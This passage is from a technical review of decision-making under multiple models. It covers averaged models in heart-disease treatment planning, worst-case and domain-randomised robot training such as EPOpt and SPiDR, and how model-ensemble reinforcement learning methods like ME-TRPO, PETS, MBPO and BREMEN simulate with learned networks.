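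The VSS was small at concentrations of 10 and 100. It tended to rise as the models became less similar, and was high in some cases at concentrations of 1 and 0.1. At a concentration of 100, the averaged model's policy was provably within 1 per cent of the upper limit in 50 of the 120 cases. The researchers could confirm this immediately because solving each model separately gives the limit. No case at the lower concentrations met this standard. The EVPI also shrank as the models became more similar, but it could remain considerable even where the VSS was small.

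The loss from averaging was largest with a few very different models, and smaller with many. Independence between states, one of the conditions for exact agreement, may explain this. If the researchers drew each state's probabilities independently, a large sample of models comes close to meeting that condition, whereas chance patterns link the states in a sample of five. Rival studies are usually few and rarely independent in this way, so the loss may be larger for them than in these tests. The tests also cover only four or eight decisions, and the loss may be larger over longer horizons.

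The choice of objective also mattered more as the models differed more. With similar models, the best achievable values for average performance, worst-case performance and the percentile criterion were close together, so a planner with such an ensemble gains little from deciding exactly how cautious to be.

In her thesis, Steimle compares the averaged model with more elaborate methods on machine maintenance and heart disease. The averaged model's policy did well on several measures, including some it was not designed to optimise. In some cases it beat the rectangular worst-case policy in every model on the list, because the worst-case policy acted too aggressively to guard against combinations of probabilities that none of the models contained.

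Steimle drew the models for these comparisons with concentrations of 10 or more, the range in which the VSS was small, so the result does not show that averaging is safe in general. She concludes that averaging may be suitable when the uncertain parameters lie close to their means, and that the alternatives can do substantially better when the parameters do not.

### Heart disease under two risk calculators

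Steimle's main medical case concerns people with type 2 diabetes, who have a raised risk of heart disease and stroke. Each year from age 54, a doctor decides whether to start any of six kinds of medication: statins and fibrates for cholesterol, and four classes of drug for blood pressure. A patient who starts a drug stays on it. The state combines the drugs the patient takes with one of four levels each for total cholesterol, "good" cholesterol and blood pressure. Adding three end states, for heart disease, stroke and death from other causes, gives 4,099 states. The problem has 64 possible actions and 20 decision times.

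The two models differ only in the risk of a heart attack or stroke, which one takes from the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) calculator and the other from the Framingham calculator. The return is the number of quality-adjusted life-years before the first such event, where a year counts for less if the patient has side effects. The table shows the gain over no treatment per 1,000 people, for the best policy under each calculator and for WSU with equal weights.

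| Policy | Men: ACC/AHA model | Men: Framingham model | Men: mean | Women: ACC/AHA model | Women: Framingham model | Women: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for ACC/AHA | 695.9 | 1,788.9 | 1,242.4 | 205.2 | 1,401.1 | 803.1 |
| Best for Framingham | 561.5 | 1,880.5 | 1,221.0 | −155.3 | 1,670.4 | 757.5 |
| WSU | 679.3 | 1,841.4 | 1,260.4 | 147.9 | 1,464.1 | 806.0 |

(The thesis prints 1,211.0 for the men's mean under the Framingham policy, but the two returns average 1,221.0.)

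Choosing the wrong calculator can harm patients, especially women. The Framingham policy starts many women on blood pressure drugs. If the ACC/AHA calculator is right, these women would be better off with no treatment, because the drugs prevent too few heart attacks and strokes to make up for their side effects. WSU avoids this harm but gives up 206 quality-adjusted life years per 1,000 women if Framingham is right.

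A worst-case planner would adopt the harmful policy. Women who follow it have fewer total quality-adjusted years in the Framingham model than in the ACC/AHA model, and no other policy gives them more in the Framingham model, so it has the best worst case. The planner would ignore what happens to women if the ACC/AHA calculator is right.

On average, however, planning for both models gains little over using the ACC/AHA policy. The gain is 18 quality-adjusted years per 1,000 men and 3 per 1,000 women, or about a week per man and a day per woman. WSU also did only slightly better than the averaged model. It took about 11 seconds to run, less time than solving the two models one after the other.

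A simple calculation suggests why averaging makes so little difference here. Suppose that the yearly risk of a heart attack or stroke is 2 per cent in one model and 4 per cent in the other. The chance of avoiding both for 20 years is 66.8 per cent in the first model and 44.2 per cent in the second, with a mean of 55.5 per cent. The averaged model, with a yearly risk of 3 per cent, gives 54.4 per cent, so the error is only about one percentage point even though one risk is twice the other. Staying healthy is also weak evidence about which model is right, since 20 years without a heart attack or stroke raises the probability of the lower-risk model only from 50 to 60 per cent.

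WSU's treatment plan is not always halfway between the two single-model policies. Both of those policies start all men on statins immediately, but they differ on fibrates and calcium channel blockers, a type of blood pressure drug. For men, WSU uses fibrates almost as widely as the ACC/AHA policy does, but it starts some of the other blood pressure drugs earlier than either policy. A doctor who chose the midpoint between the two policies for each drug would not arrive at WSU's plan.

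Better evidence about risk could be worth more than better planning. Steimle calculates that the expected value of perfect information is at most 28 quality-adjusted life years per 1,000 men and 132 per 1,000 women. The true values may be lower because these figures include any amount by which WSU falls short of the best policy, but they suggest that research on women's cardiovascular risk would be particularly valuable.

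### Prostate cancer screening under several models

In *Optimal healthcare decision making under multiple mathematical models* (2018), Dimitris Bertsimas, John Silberholz and Thomas Trikalinos looked for prostate cancer screening schedules that perform well in several published simulations. According to Steimle, they treated the simulations as equally credible and scored each schedule by its average and worst-case performance across them. They used a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a schedule and keeps the improvements.

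The search produces a range of schedules, each with a different balance between average and worst-case performance. Any other schedule it found that does better on one measure does worse on the other. Policymakers can therefore see how much average benefit they would give up for more protection against the most pessimistic simulation before deciding how cautious to be.

This approach also works when the models themselves can't be averaged. Averaging transition probabilities requires models with the same states, but simulations from different research groups may divide the course of a disease into different stages. An analyst can still run the same screening schedule in each simulation and average the results.

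## Does training across many simulators beat training on the average simulator?

An engineer who trains a robot in simulation usually cannot write down every transition probability, so she cannot use the exact methods of the previous section. She can still vary the simulator's physical parameters, run the same policy in each version and compare the returns. In tests on simulated and real robots, policies trained across many versions have generally done better than policies trained in one simulator with average parameters. Emphasising the versions where the policy does worst can make failures much rarer, but a badly tuned robust method can do worse than plain averaging.

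### How EPOpt trains on the worst runs

Rajeswaran and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. Their simulated robot, a one-legged hopper, has three joints. At each step, the network receives 12 numbers describing the robot's position and motion and outputs a torque for each joint. The reward is the robot's forward speed plus 1 for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the hopper falls.

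Their method, EPOpt, aims to maximise CVaR, the mean return over the worst fraction ε of models. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters, giving 240 simulators.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator.
3. Rank the 240 runs by return and keep the worst fraction ε.
4. Update the policy using only those runs.

With ε = 0.1, the update uses 24 runs and discards the other 216. The update is a standard policy gradient step, which makes the actions from the more successful runs more likely. A small ε made learning unstable at the start, because it discarded the few good runs that an untrained policy needs to improve. The researchers therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and switched to the chosen ε for the next 100.

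Step 3 runs each simulator only once, so a low return may reflect either a model in which the policy does badly or an unlucky run. Suppose that half of the 240 simulators have slippery ground, where the hopper always earns 2,000. The other half have good ground, where it stumbles in a fifth of its runs, earning 1,000 in those and 3,500 in the rest. Its expected return is 2,000 on slippery ground and 3,000 on good ground, so the worst tenth of the models are all slippery. But the lowest-scoring tenth of the runs are the 24 stumbles, all on good ground. Training on those runs may suit an engineer who wants to avoid falls, but it leaves out the slippery models, where the policy does worst on average.

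### What the hopper results show

For the main comparison, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. They then tested each policy on a grid of parameter values without further training. The table shows the returns.

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with mean parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
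| Ensemble, all runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Ensemble, worst fifth (ε = 0.2) | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Ensemble, worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Ensemble, worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on the ensemble raised the mean return by 1,514, or 89 per cent, even with no emphasis on bad cases. Restricting the updates to the worst tenth of runs then lowered the mean by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Most of the gain in the lower tail therefore came from this restriction.

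A return of 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping forward for the whole run without falling. By that standard, the policy trained at mean parameters failed in more than half of the tests. The policy trained on all runs failed in more than a quarter, since its 25th percentile return was 1,928. The policy trained with ε = 0.1 failed in fewer than a tenth.

Focusing training on the worst runs had limits. Even with ε = 0.05, the 5th percentile stayed well below 2,500, and both the mean and the 10th percentile were lower than with ε = 0.1. Training on the worst half also gave a lower 10th percentile than training on all runs, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance variation in training.

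The simulator with mean parameters averages mass and friction, whereas the averaged model defined earlier averages transition probabilities. The braking car example illustrated the error of averaging parameters instead. Redrawing the physical parameters at every step of a run would come closer to the averaged model, but Rajeswaran and colleagues did not train a policy that way. Their result therefore shows the loss in performance from ignoring uncertainty about the parameters, but not how much of that loss a planner could avoid by averaging transition probabilities.

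In a simpler experiment, three policies, each trained at a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9), made the hopper fall over at masses only slightly different from the training mass. A policy trained with EPOpt on a spread of masses around 6 succeeded almost uniformly from 3 to 9, with hardly any loss of return at any mass.

### Errors outside the ensemble

The real system may differ from the simulators in a property that the engineer did not think to vary. To test how a policy copes with such a difference, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy still coped with a broad range of masses, so varying the other properties evidently helped, but the range was narrower than when training had varied mass too.

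They also tested the method when the engineer's initial guess about the parameters is badly wrong. The target was a hopper whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the training distribution. After each run on the target, the method sampled many parameter sets, weighted each one by Bayes' rule according to how well it explained the run, and fitted a new distribution to the weighted sets. It then retrained the policy on simulators from this distribution.

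Five runs on the target were enough to produce a policy that earned a reward of more than 2,500, and 11 were enough for a good one. Learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 runs to reach the same level. These counts exclude runs in the training simulators, and each policy update needs 240 of those. The target was also a simulated hopper from the same family, so one set of parameters matched it exactly. There may be no exact match for a real robot, and the sampling requires much more computation as the number of uncertain parameters grows.

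### Choosing which simulators to run

EPOpt runs 240 simulations and uses only 24 of them. Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019), in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, reduce this waste by predicting where the policy will do badly. Their algorithm first makes a small number of exploratory runs, say 24, and fits a polynomial that predicts return from the physical parameters. It concentrates these runs on parameters where it predicts a low return. It then draws 240 parameter sets from the usual distribution and runs only the 24 with the lowest predicted returns, for a total of 48 runs instead of 240.

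In a test where only torso mass varied, the resulting policies roughly matched or exceeded EPOpt's published performance on the hopper and on a simulated two-legged runner, except for a hopper policy trained with just 30 runs per round. The polynomial may also reduce the effect of bad luck, because it estimates how return depends on the parameters instead of ranking single runs. That benefit depends on the polynomial fitting well.

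Engineers have applied similar ideas without the CVaR objective. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes active domain randomisation, which searches for the simulator parameters that are most informative or most difficult for the current policy.

### Domain randomisation

Training on all the runs, with ε = 1, is a form of domain randomisation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes training on widely varied dynamics as one of the most common ways to deal with differences between simulators and real robots. The engineer draws new physical parameters at the start of each run and trains the policy to earn the highest average return. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective as

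max over π of E[ J(π; ξ) ],

where ξ is a set of simulator parameters and J(π; ξ) is the expected return of policy π in that simulator. This is average performance, with a probability distribution over ξ in place of the weights λₘ.

*Physical AI* also advises engineers to redraw each parameter as often as it varies in reality. A robot's mass should therefore stay fixed throughout a run, while wind gusts may change from moment to moment.

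The earlier control problem shows how much this matters. In that problem, x′ = x + bu, where b is 0.8 with probability 0.9 and 2.8 with probability 0.1. The table compares the best fixed rule of the form u = −kx under each of four methods. Costs are multiples of the square of the starting state.

| Method | k | Cost if b = 0.8 | Cost if b = 2.8 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value of b | 1 | 1.04 | Infinite | Infinite |
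| New b at every step | 0.735 | 1.20 | Infinite | Infinite |
| New b for every run | 0.603 | 1.37 | 1.90 | 1.42 |
| Worst case | 0.556 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Only the last two methods keep the state under control whichever value of b is right. Moving from domain randomisation to the worst-case rule raises the average cost by about 2 per cent and cuts the cost in the unlikely model by 24 per cent.

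Domain randomisation is robust in this problem because an unstable system has an infinite cost, and even a small chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite. The hopper, by contrast, loses only a limited amount of reward when it falls. A policy can therefore fall in some runs and still have a high average reward if it earns enough in the others, which may be why the policy trained on all runs had such a poor 10th percentile.

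### How much data each method needs

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of designing a controller for a linear system with unknown dynamics and a quadratic cost. The engineer runs N experiments, estimates the dynamics and calculates a region that very probably contains the true values. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the region. Robust control here minimises the maximum regret over the region.

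With enough data, and ignoring constant factors, their bounds on the extra cost are

(1/N) tr(HF⁻¹) for certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, and

(1/N) d ‖HF⁻¹‖ for robust control.

F measures how much an experiment reveals about the unknown parameters, H measures how much errors in them raise the cost, and d is the number of parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of the sources of error, whereas the robust bound counts every source as if it were the most harmful. If there are ten sources, one contributing 1 and the others 0.1 each, the trace bound is proportional to 1.9 and the robust bound to 10.

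No method can improve on the first rate, so with enough data domain randomisation loses at most a constant factor by allowing for uncertainty. The robust bound also falls as 1/N, faster than the 1/√N guaranteed for the earlier robust method. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is less efficient when data is plentiful, but they have not proved it.

With little data, certainty equivalence can fail completely. In one example, the system is x′ = 1.05x + u plus noise, and control is expensive. An engineer who estimates the coefficient as 1.01 chooses u = −0.0424x. In her model the state shrinks by about 3 per cent a step, but in the real system it grows by 0.8 per cent a step without limit. A robust controller designed for any range of coefficients that lies between 0.3 and 1.8 and includes 1.05 avoids this.

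The theory supports robust control's advantage over certainty equivalence when data are scarce. It does not support the same advantage for domain randomisation, whose guarantee requires more data than the one for certainty equivalence. In simulations, however, domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised a system with three state variables using fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, across 500 random repetitions. As the data increased, domain randomisation improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. It also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce.

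In a follow-up, *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient-based training finds the controller with the lowest average cost over a sample of systems if the systems are very similar. In their numerical tests, training failed only when no single controller could stabilise every system. They also replaced the average cost with the exponential criterion that Bäuerle and Rieder use. Adjusting a single parameter then gradually shifts the goal from minimising the average cost, as in domain randomisation, towards minimising the worst-case cost. Training still converged in their test of this criterion.

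The same researchers tried domain randomisation on a real rotary pendulum whose physical parameters they knew only roughly. The randomised controller held the pendulum upright more often than one designed as if the estimates were exact.

Training is also more reliable if the engineer keeps drawing new simulators. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, compare drawing new systems at every update with reusing a fixed set. For the same amount of computing, new draws produced better controllers that varied less between training runs. A policy trained on a fixed set can adapt to that sample's peculiarities, just as a policy trained in one simulator adapts to that simulator.

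### Results on real robots

The theory largely leaves open how widely to randomise. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) tested this on racing quadcopters, using policies trained in simulation with different amounts of randomisation. On the real aircraft, rewards rose as randomisation fell from 30 to 10 per cent, but with none, the quadcopter no longer flew through the gates. One policy trained for two sizes of quadcopter completed the course on both, but slightly more slowly than the policies tuned to each.

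*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained on too wide a range of dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them, and so lose speed and precision on the actual robot. The book recommends measuring the important dynamics as accurately as is practical, then randomising over what remains uncertain.

Recorded data from the real robot can help in choosing the distribution of simulators. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) examines methods that fit this distribution to such data before training begins. For uniform randomisation over M candidate simulators, an existing upper bound on the loss of performance in the real world grows as M³ log M, so doubling M raises the bound more than eightfold. The actual loss may grow far more slowly.

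A policy can also meet a safety limit on average while far exceeding it in one simulator. Suppose the limit on a robot's safety cost is 10, and its policy incurs 2 in nine simulators and 70 in a tenth. The average is 8.8, so the policy passes, but its cost would be seven times the limit if the tenth simulator were right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this kind with a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation met their safety limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines.

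SPiDR keeps the ordinary training procedure but adds a penalty to the safety cost. At each step, it predicts the next state with several simulators and makes the penalty proportional to the variance of their predictions, which discourages the robot from entering situations where the simulators disagree. The resulting policies met the safety limits on both the car and the Go1. The car also performed its task better than with plain randomisation, because it drove more cautiously and didn't overshoot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward in moving from simulation to reality.

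As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method that uses risk measures of the same general kind as CVaR. With its default settings, RAMU followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials on the real Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. RAMU might have done better with tuning, and the two methods performed about equally well in several standard simulated tasks. The researchers tested training at nominal parameters only in simulation, where both this approach and plain randomisation broke the safety limits in all six tasks.

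Worst-case performance can also help an engineer choose among policies after training. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) estimates each policy's worst performance if conditions differed from the simulator's by a limited amount, then uses these estimates to predict how the policies will rank in reality. In tests with walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, the estimates were useful predictors, although the predicted ranking varied somewhat with how large a difference the engineer allowed.

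## Do reinforcement learning methods with learned ensembles really avoid averaging?

Most reinforcement learning methods that learn an ensemble of models still optimise their policies for the averaged model. They pick a new ensemble member at random for every step of a simulated run, which generates the same runs, with the same probabilities, as the averaged model would. Keeping one member for a whole run would instead measure the policy's average performance across the ensemble. That is the better objective in principle, but in one direct test it produced less reliable policies, probably because learned models contain errors that a policy can exploit.

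### How a learned model misleads a policy

These methods alternate between collecting data and improving a policy. The program acts in the real system (in most tests, itself a physics simulator) and records each state, action and next state. It then trains neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and improves the policy on runs simulated with those networks. This can greatly reduce the experience needed from the real system.

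Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, train each network f to minimise its mean squared error over the N recorded steps:

(1/N) Σ ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖².

Their networks all learn from the same data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) instead gives each of five networks its own bootstrap sample. These networks predict a variance as well as a mean, so each can represent randomness in the dynamics. Far from the data, the predicted variance sometimes fell towards zero or grew extremely large, so the researchers restricted it to the range it took on the training data.

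A network can predict the recorded steps well and still be unreliable for planning. It is accurate for states like those in the data, but policy optimisation favours states with high predicted rewards, and some of those predictions are high only because the network is wrong. Suppose a policy can choose among 1,000 untried manoeuvres that are all worth 0, and the network's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2, so optimisation will select that manoeuvre over a familiar one that really is worth 2.

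Kurutach and colleagues observed this with a simulated swimming robot. When they trained the policy in a single network, its predicted performance rose during each round of optimisation while its real performance fell. Testing the policy from fresh starting states helped only partly, because the scores came from the same network and contained the same errors.

Averaging over an ensemble reduces such errors. If one of five networks wrongly predicts that a leap will gain 100 and the others predict no gain, the average predicted gain is 20. The policy will still choose the leap over a real gain of 10, but no longer over a real gain of 30.

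### Why per-step resampling is averaging

Suppose the simulator draws a new member at every step, choosing member m with probability λₘ. The next state then has probability

Σₘ λₘ pₘ(s′ | s, a) = p̄(s′ | s, a).

Because the draws are independent, a whole run from a given starting state has probability

Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p̄(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. This is exactly the run's probability in the averaged model, so the policy's mean return over many such runs approaches V̄(π), its return in the averaged model.

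If the simulator instead draws one member at the start and keeps it, the probability is

Σₘ λₘ Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) pₘ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

and the mean return approaches A(π), the average performance. The only difference is whether the averaging over members happens at every step or once for the whole run. With five equally likely networks, a resampled run of ten steps stays with the same network about once in two million runs. Almost every run therefore combines predictions from networks that cannot all be right.

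Neither objective is worst-case performance, because neither formula picks out the member with the lowest return.

The averaged model does have one statistical advantage, which is that its log loss is never higher than the mean log loss of the members. Log loss is a common measure of a prediction's error, defined as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If two members gave the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The averaged model gave it a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. The averaged model is therefore usually a better one-step simulator than a member picked at random, even though it misrepresents doubt that lasts for a whole run.

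### Five methods, from PILCO to BREMEN

Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen's PILCO (2011) uses a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that represents infinitely many plausible functions and becomes less certain away from the data. At each step, PILCO predicts a distribution of states, then replaces it with a bell curve with the same mean and variance, a technique called moment matching. PILCO treats uncertainty about the model as fresh noise at each step, so it in effect optimises for the averaged model, with the bell curve as an extra approximation. That approximation can be poor. If half the plausible functions predict a next state of −1 and the other half predict +1, the bell curve puts a 38 per cent chance on states between −0.5 and 0.5, which none of the functions predicts.

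Kurutach and colleagues' method, ME-TRPO, replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. It picks a network at random for every simulated step, so it too optimises for the averaged model. It improves the policy with trust-region updates, which limit how much the policy can change at once. On six simulated robot tasks, ME-TRPO matched methods that learn without a model while using about a hundredth of the data. Results kept improving as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20.

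Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, has no separate policy network. At every real step, the planner proposes many sequences of actions and simulates each one with 20 "particles", or parallel copies of the current state. It searches for the sequence with the highest mean reward, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the state that results. The particles can move in two ways:

- **TS1** draws a new network for each particle at every step, so the planner optimises for the averaged model.
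- **TS∞** keeps each particle with one network, so the planner maximises the average performance of a fixed sequence of actions up to its planning horizon.

Chua and colleagues note that TS∞ reflects the assumption that the true system does not change over time. TS∞ also lets an analyst separate randomness in the system from uncertainty about the model, whereas TS1 mixes the two because each particle passes through many networks.

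*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced *model-based policy optimisation*, or MBPO. Earlier methods often simulated a few long runs from the system's usual starting states. MBPO simulates many short runs from states the program has visited in the real system. It draws a network at random for each step, so the runs again come from the averaged model.

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduces BREMEN, a method for systems where trying out a new policy is costly or risky. BREMEN simulates steps exactly as ME-TRPO does, and therefore optimises for the averaged model. Unlike ME-TRPO, it begins each round of optimisation by training the policy to imitate the one that collected the latest data. It then improves the policy with a limited number of trust-region updates. BREMEN learned successful policies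 after deploying only 5 to 10 different ones in the real system, whereas ME-TRPO normally deploys 100 to 300.

### Do persistent models produce better policies?

Kurutach and colleagues compared the two kinds of simulation using five networks. Drawing a new network at every step was the most robust across their tasks. Keeping one network for each run could let the policy overfit to one or more of the networks. Using the mean or median of the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting either, and on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, performance declined later in training.

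The case for average performance, which this result seems to contradict, assumes that every member is a credible description of the system. A learned network may be credible near the data but make absurd predictions elsewhere. Suppose that one of five networks wrongly predicts a reward of 100 for a manoeuvre that takes three steps. With persistent models, a fifth of the runs collect the false reward, which adds 20 to the mean return. With resampling, a run collects it only by drawing the faulty network three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 125, so the false reward adds only 0.8.

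Resampling does not protect against every kind of error. If the faulty network predicts the reward after a single step, and the policy can try for ten steps, 89 per cent of resampled runs collect it at least once, compared with 20 per cent of persistent runs. The results of Kurutach and colleagues would make sense if most of the harmful errors in their tasks took several steps to exploit, but they did not test this explanation.

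Chua and colleagues compared several ways of simulating steps and found that the type of network mattered more. Ensembles of networks that predict variances did best on every task except cartpole, a simple balancing problem. More advanced ways of carrying uncertainty forward seemed to offer "only minor improvements". That conclusion does not favour either TS1 or TS∞. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) lists the rewards Chua and colleagues obtained, with a single entry for trajectory sampling. Higher rewards are better, even when they are negative.

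| Task | Mean prediction | Moment matching | Trajectory sampling | Trajectory sampling, networks without variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 180 | 181 | 183 | 181 |
| Robot arm, pushing | −48 | −46 | −46 | −93 |
| Robot arm, reaching | −44 | −45 | −43 | −96 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,700 | 200 | 7,100 | 3,950 |

The first three columns differ little on three of the tasks. On the half-cheetah, however, planning on the mean prediction reduced the reward by a fifth, and moment matching failed almost completely. The choice between TS1 and TS∞ matters less in PETS, probably because the planner returns to a real state at every step. Errors from resampling can therefore accumulate only up to the planning horizon.

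Shahid and Fleming also tested how well different methods forecast long runs. Their version of trajectory sampling keeps each particle with one network, while their moment matching merges all the predictions into one bell curve at every step. They used five standard systems of differential equations, including a predator-prey model, with three levels of measurement noise. For each method, they took nine intervals meant to contain from 10 to 90 per cent of outcomes and summed the squared differences between the intended and actual shares, so a perfect score is zero.

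The mean error was 0.075 for trajectory sampling and 0.68 for moment matching, whose intervals were far too narrow. This is expected in theory. If two networks drift in opposite directions by 0.01 a step, their predictions are each 1 away from the centre after 100 steps, but resampling between them at each step gives a standard deviation of only 0.1. Moment matching was better calibrated in two of the 15 cases, both at the highest noise level.

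The forecasting test supports persistent models, but not conclusively. Moment matching merges the networks and also forces their predictions into a bell curve, so the test does not isolate the effect of resampling. The test also measures forecast quality, and large differences in forecast quality need not lead to large differences in reward. In the planning results for cartpole, for example, moment matching scored almost as well as trajectory sampling.

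### Short simulated runs

Resampled and persistent simulation differ less in short runs because there are fewer steps over which to mix the networks. In a one-step run, the two methods are identical because each draws a single network. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020), a variant of MBPO, uses one-step runs. With five networks, a two-step resampled run uses the same network for both predictions a fifth of the time.

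Starting from real states also keeps the simulation near the data, where the networks tend to agree. As the prize contests showed, the averaged model's error can shrink with the square of the disagreement. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that longer runs can take simulated data further from real data, and adapts MBPO's runs to where the model seems trustworthy.

But short runs do not make MBPO optimise average performance. MBPO also learns a value function, a network that estimates the long-run return from each state and so covers everything that happens after a short run ends. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) writes out the target for this network. With M equally weighted models, the target for a simulated step is

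r(s, a) + γ (1/M) Σₘ E[ V(s′) | model m ].

This is the Bellman equation of the averaged model. The value function builds a long-run forecast from one-step predictions, averaging over the networks at every step. Even if each short run used only one network, the shared value function would still pool the networks' predictions. Estimating average performance across the networks would require a separate value function for each one, much as Weight-Select-Update keeps a separate value for every model.

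*On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how MBPO trains the policy on a chosen mixture of real and simulated data. The real steps all come from one unchanging system, so they bring the value function closer to the true values in states that the program has visited.

### Staying close to the data

BREMEN's results suggest that resampling alone is weak protection against exploitation. Matsushima and colleagues ran several methods on a fixed set of one million recorded steps, with no further data collection. The table shows the mean total reward.

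| Task | Policy that collected the data | Imitation only | ME-TRPO | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,191 | 1,321 | 1,258 | 3,328 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,126 | 4,281 | 1,804 | 8,055 |
| Hopper | 1,128 | 1,341 | 518 | 2,058 |
| Walker | 1,376 | 1,421 | 211 | 2,346 |

ME-TRPO did worse than the policy that collected the data on three of the four tasks. Normally it can try out a policy that exploits the networks, discover the mistake and retrain, but it cannot do this with fixed data. BREMEN resamples networks in the same way but outperformed ME-TRPO on every task, which suggests that starting from imitation and making limited changes helps.

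Matsushima and colleagues explain this with a bound from the MBPO paper. A policy's real return is at least its return in the model minus

2γR(ε₁ + 2ε₂)/(1 − γ)² + 4Rε₂/(1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible reward per step, ε₁ is the model's error on states like those in the data, and ε₂ is how far the policy has moved from the one that collected them. Staying close to the earlier policy keeps ε₂ small. As a numerical guarantee, however, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε₁ = 0.01, it subtracts 198 even if the policy has not changed at all, although the return can never exceed 100.

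### Checking for improvement in each member

ME-TRPO does evaluate the networks separately to decide how long to keep optimising. Every five updates, it runs the old and new policies in each network and calculates the share of networks in which the new policy does better. The round continues while this share is above 70 per cent and stops if the policy keeps failing the test for 25 updates.

In the test, each network makes all the predictions for its own runs, so the models are persistent. A policy that gains a large false reward in one network but does worse in the rest will fail the test, however high its average reward. This helps explain why ME-TRPO can train on the averaged model without simply exploiting its errors.

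The test counts the networks in which the policy improves and ignores the size of the gains and losses, so it guarantees neither good average performance nor a good worst case. With five networks, an update passes if it gains 1 in four of them and loses 100 in the fifth, although it lowers the average by 19.2. An update fails if it gains 100 in three networks and loses 1 in the other two, although it raises the average by 59.6.

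### Can a single model do as well?

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* argues that ensembles help MBPO mainly by making its value function smoother. The researchers first trained MBPO on a simulated humanoid with four kinds of model: a single network or an ensemble of seven, with or without predicted variances. The ensemble with variances did much better than the rest, even though its squared prediction error was similar to that of the single network without variances.

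The value functions differed more. A value function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in the state, so that

|V(ŝ) − V(s′)| ≤ L ‖ŝ − s′‖,

where ŝ is the predicted next state and s′ the real one. A prediction error of 0.01 can therefore change the estimated value by up to 10 if L is 1,000, but by only 0.1 if L is 10. The researchers found that training on the ensemble produced a value function with a much smaller upper bound on L, and hence smaller errors in value. Their explanation is that the ensemble's varied predictions act like noise, which stops the value function from changing sharply between nearby states.

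To test this idea, they went back to a single network without variances and smoothed the value function directly. Their better method, robust regularisation, looks for small changes to the state that alter the estimated value most, and trains the value function to respond less to them. They compared it with MBPO's usual ensemble on five simulated robots, running each experiment with eight random seeds.

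The single network with robust regularisation matched or beat the ensemble on all five tasks. On the humanoid task, it reached the ensemble's final performance in about 60 per cent as many real steps. It also took less computing time, as the following figures for 200,000 real steps show.

| Method | Walker, hours | Ant, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| Single network with robust regularisation | 45.4 | 48.3 |
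| Ensemble with predicted variances | 60.0 | 62.3 |

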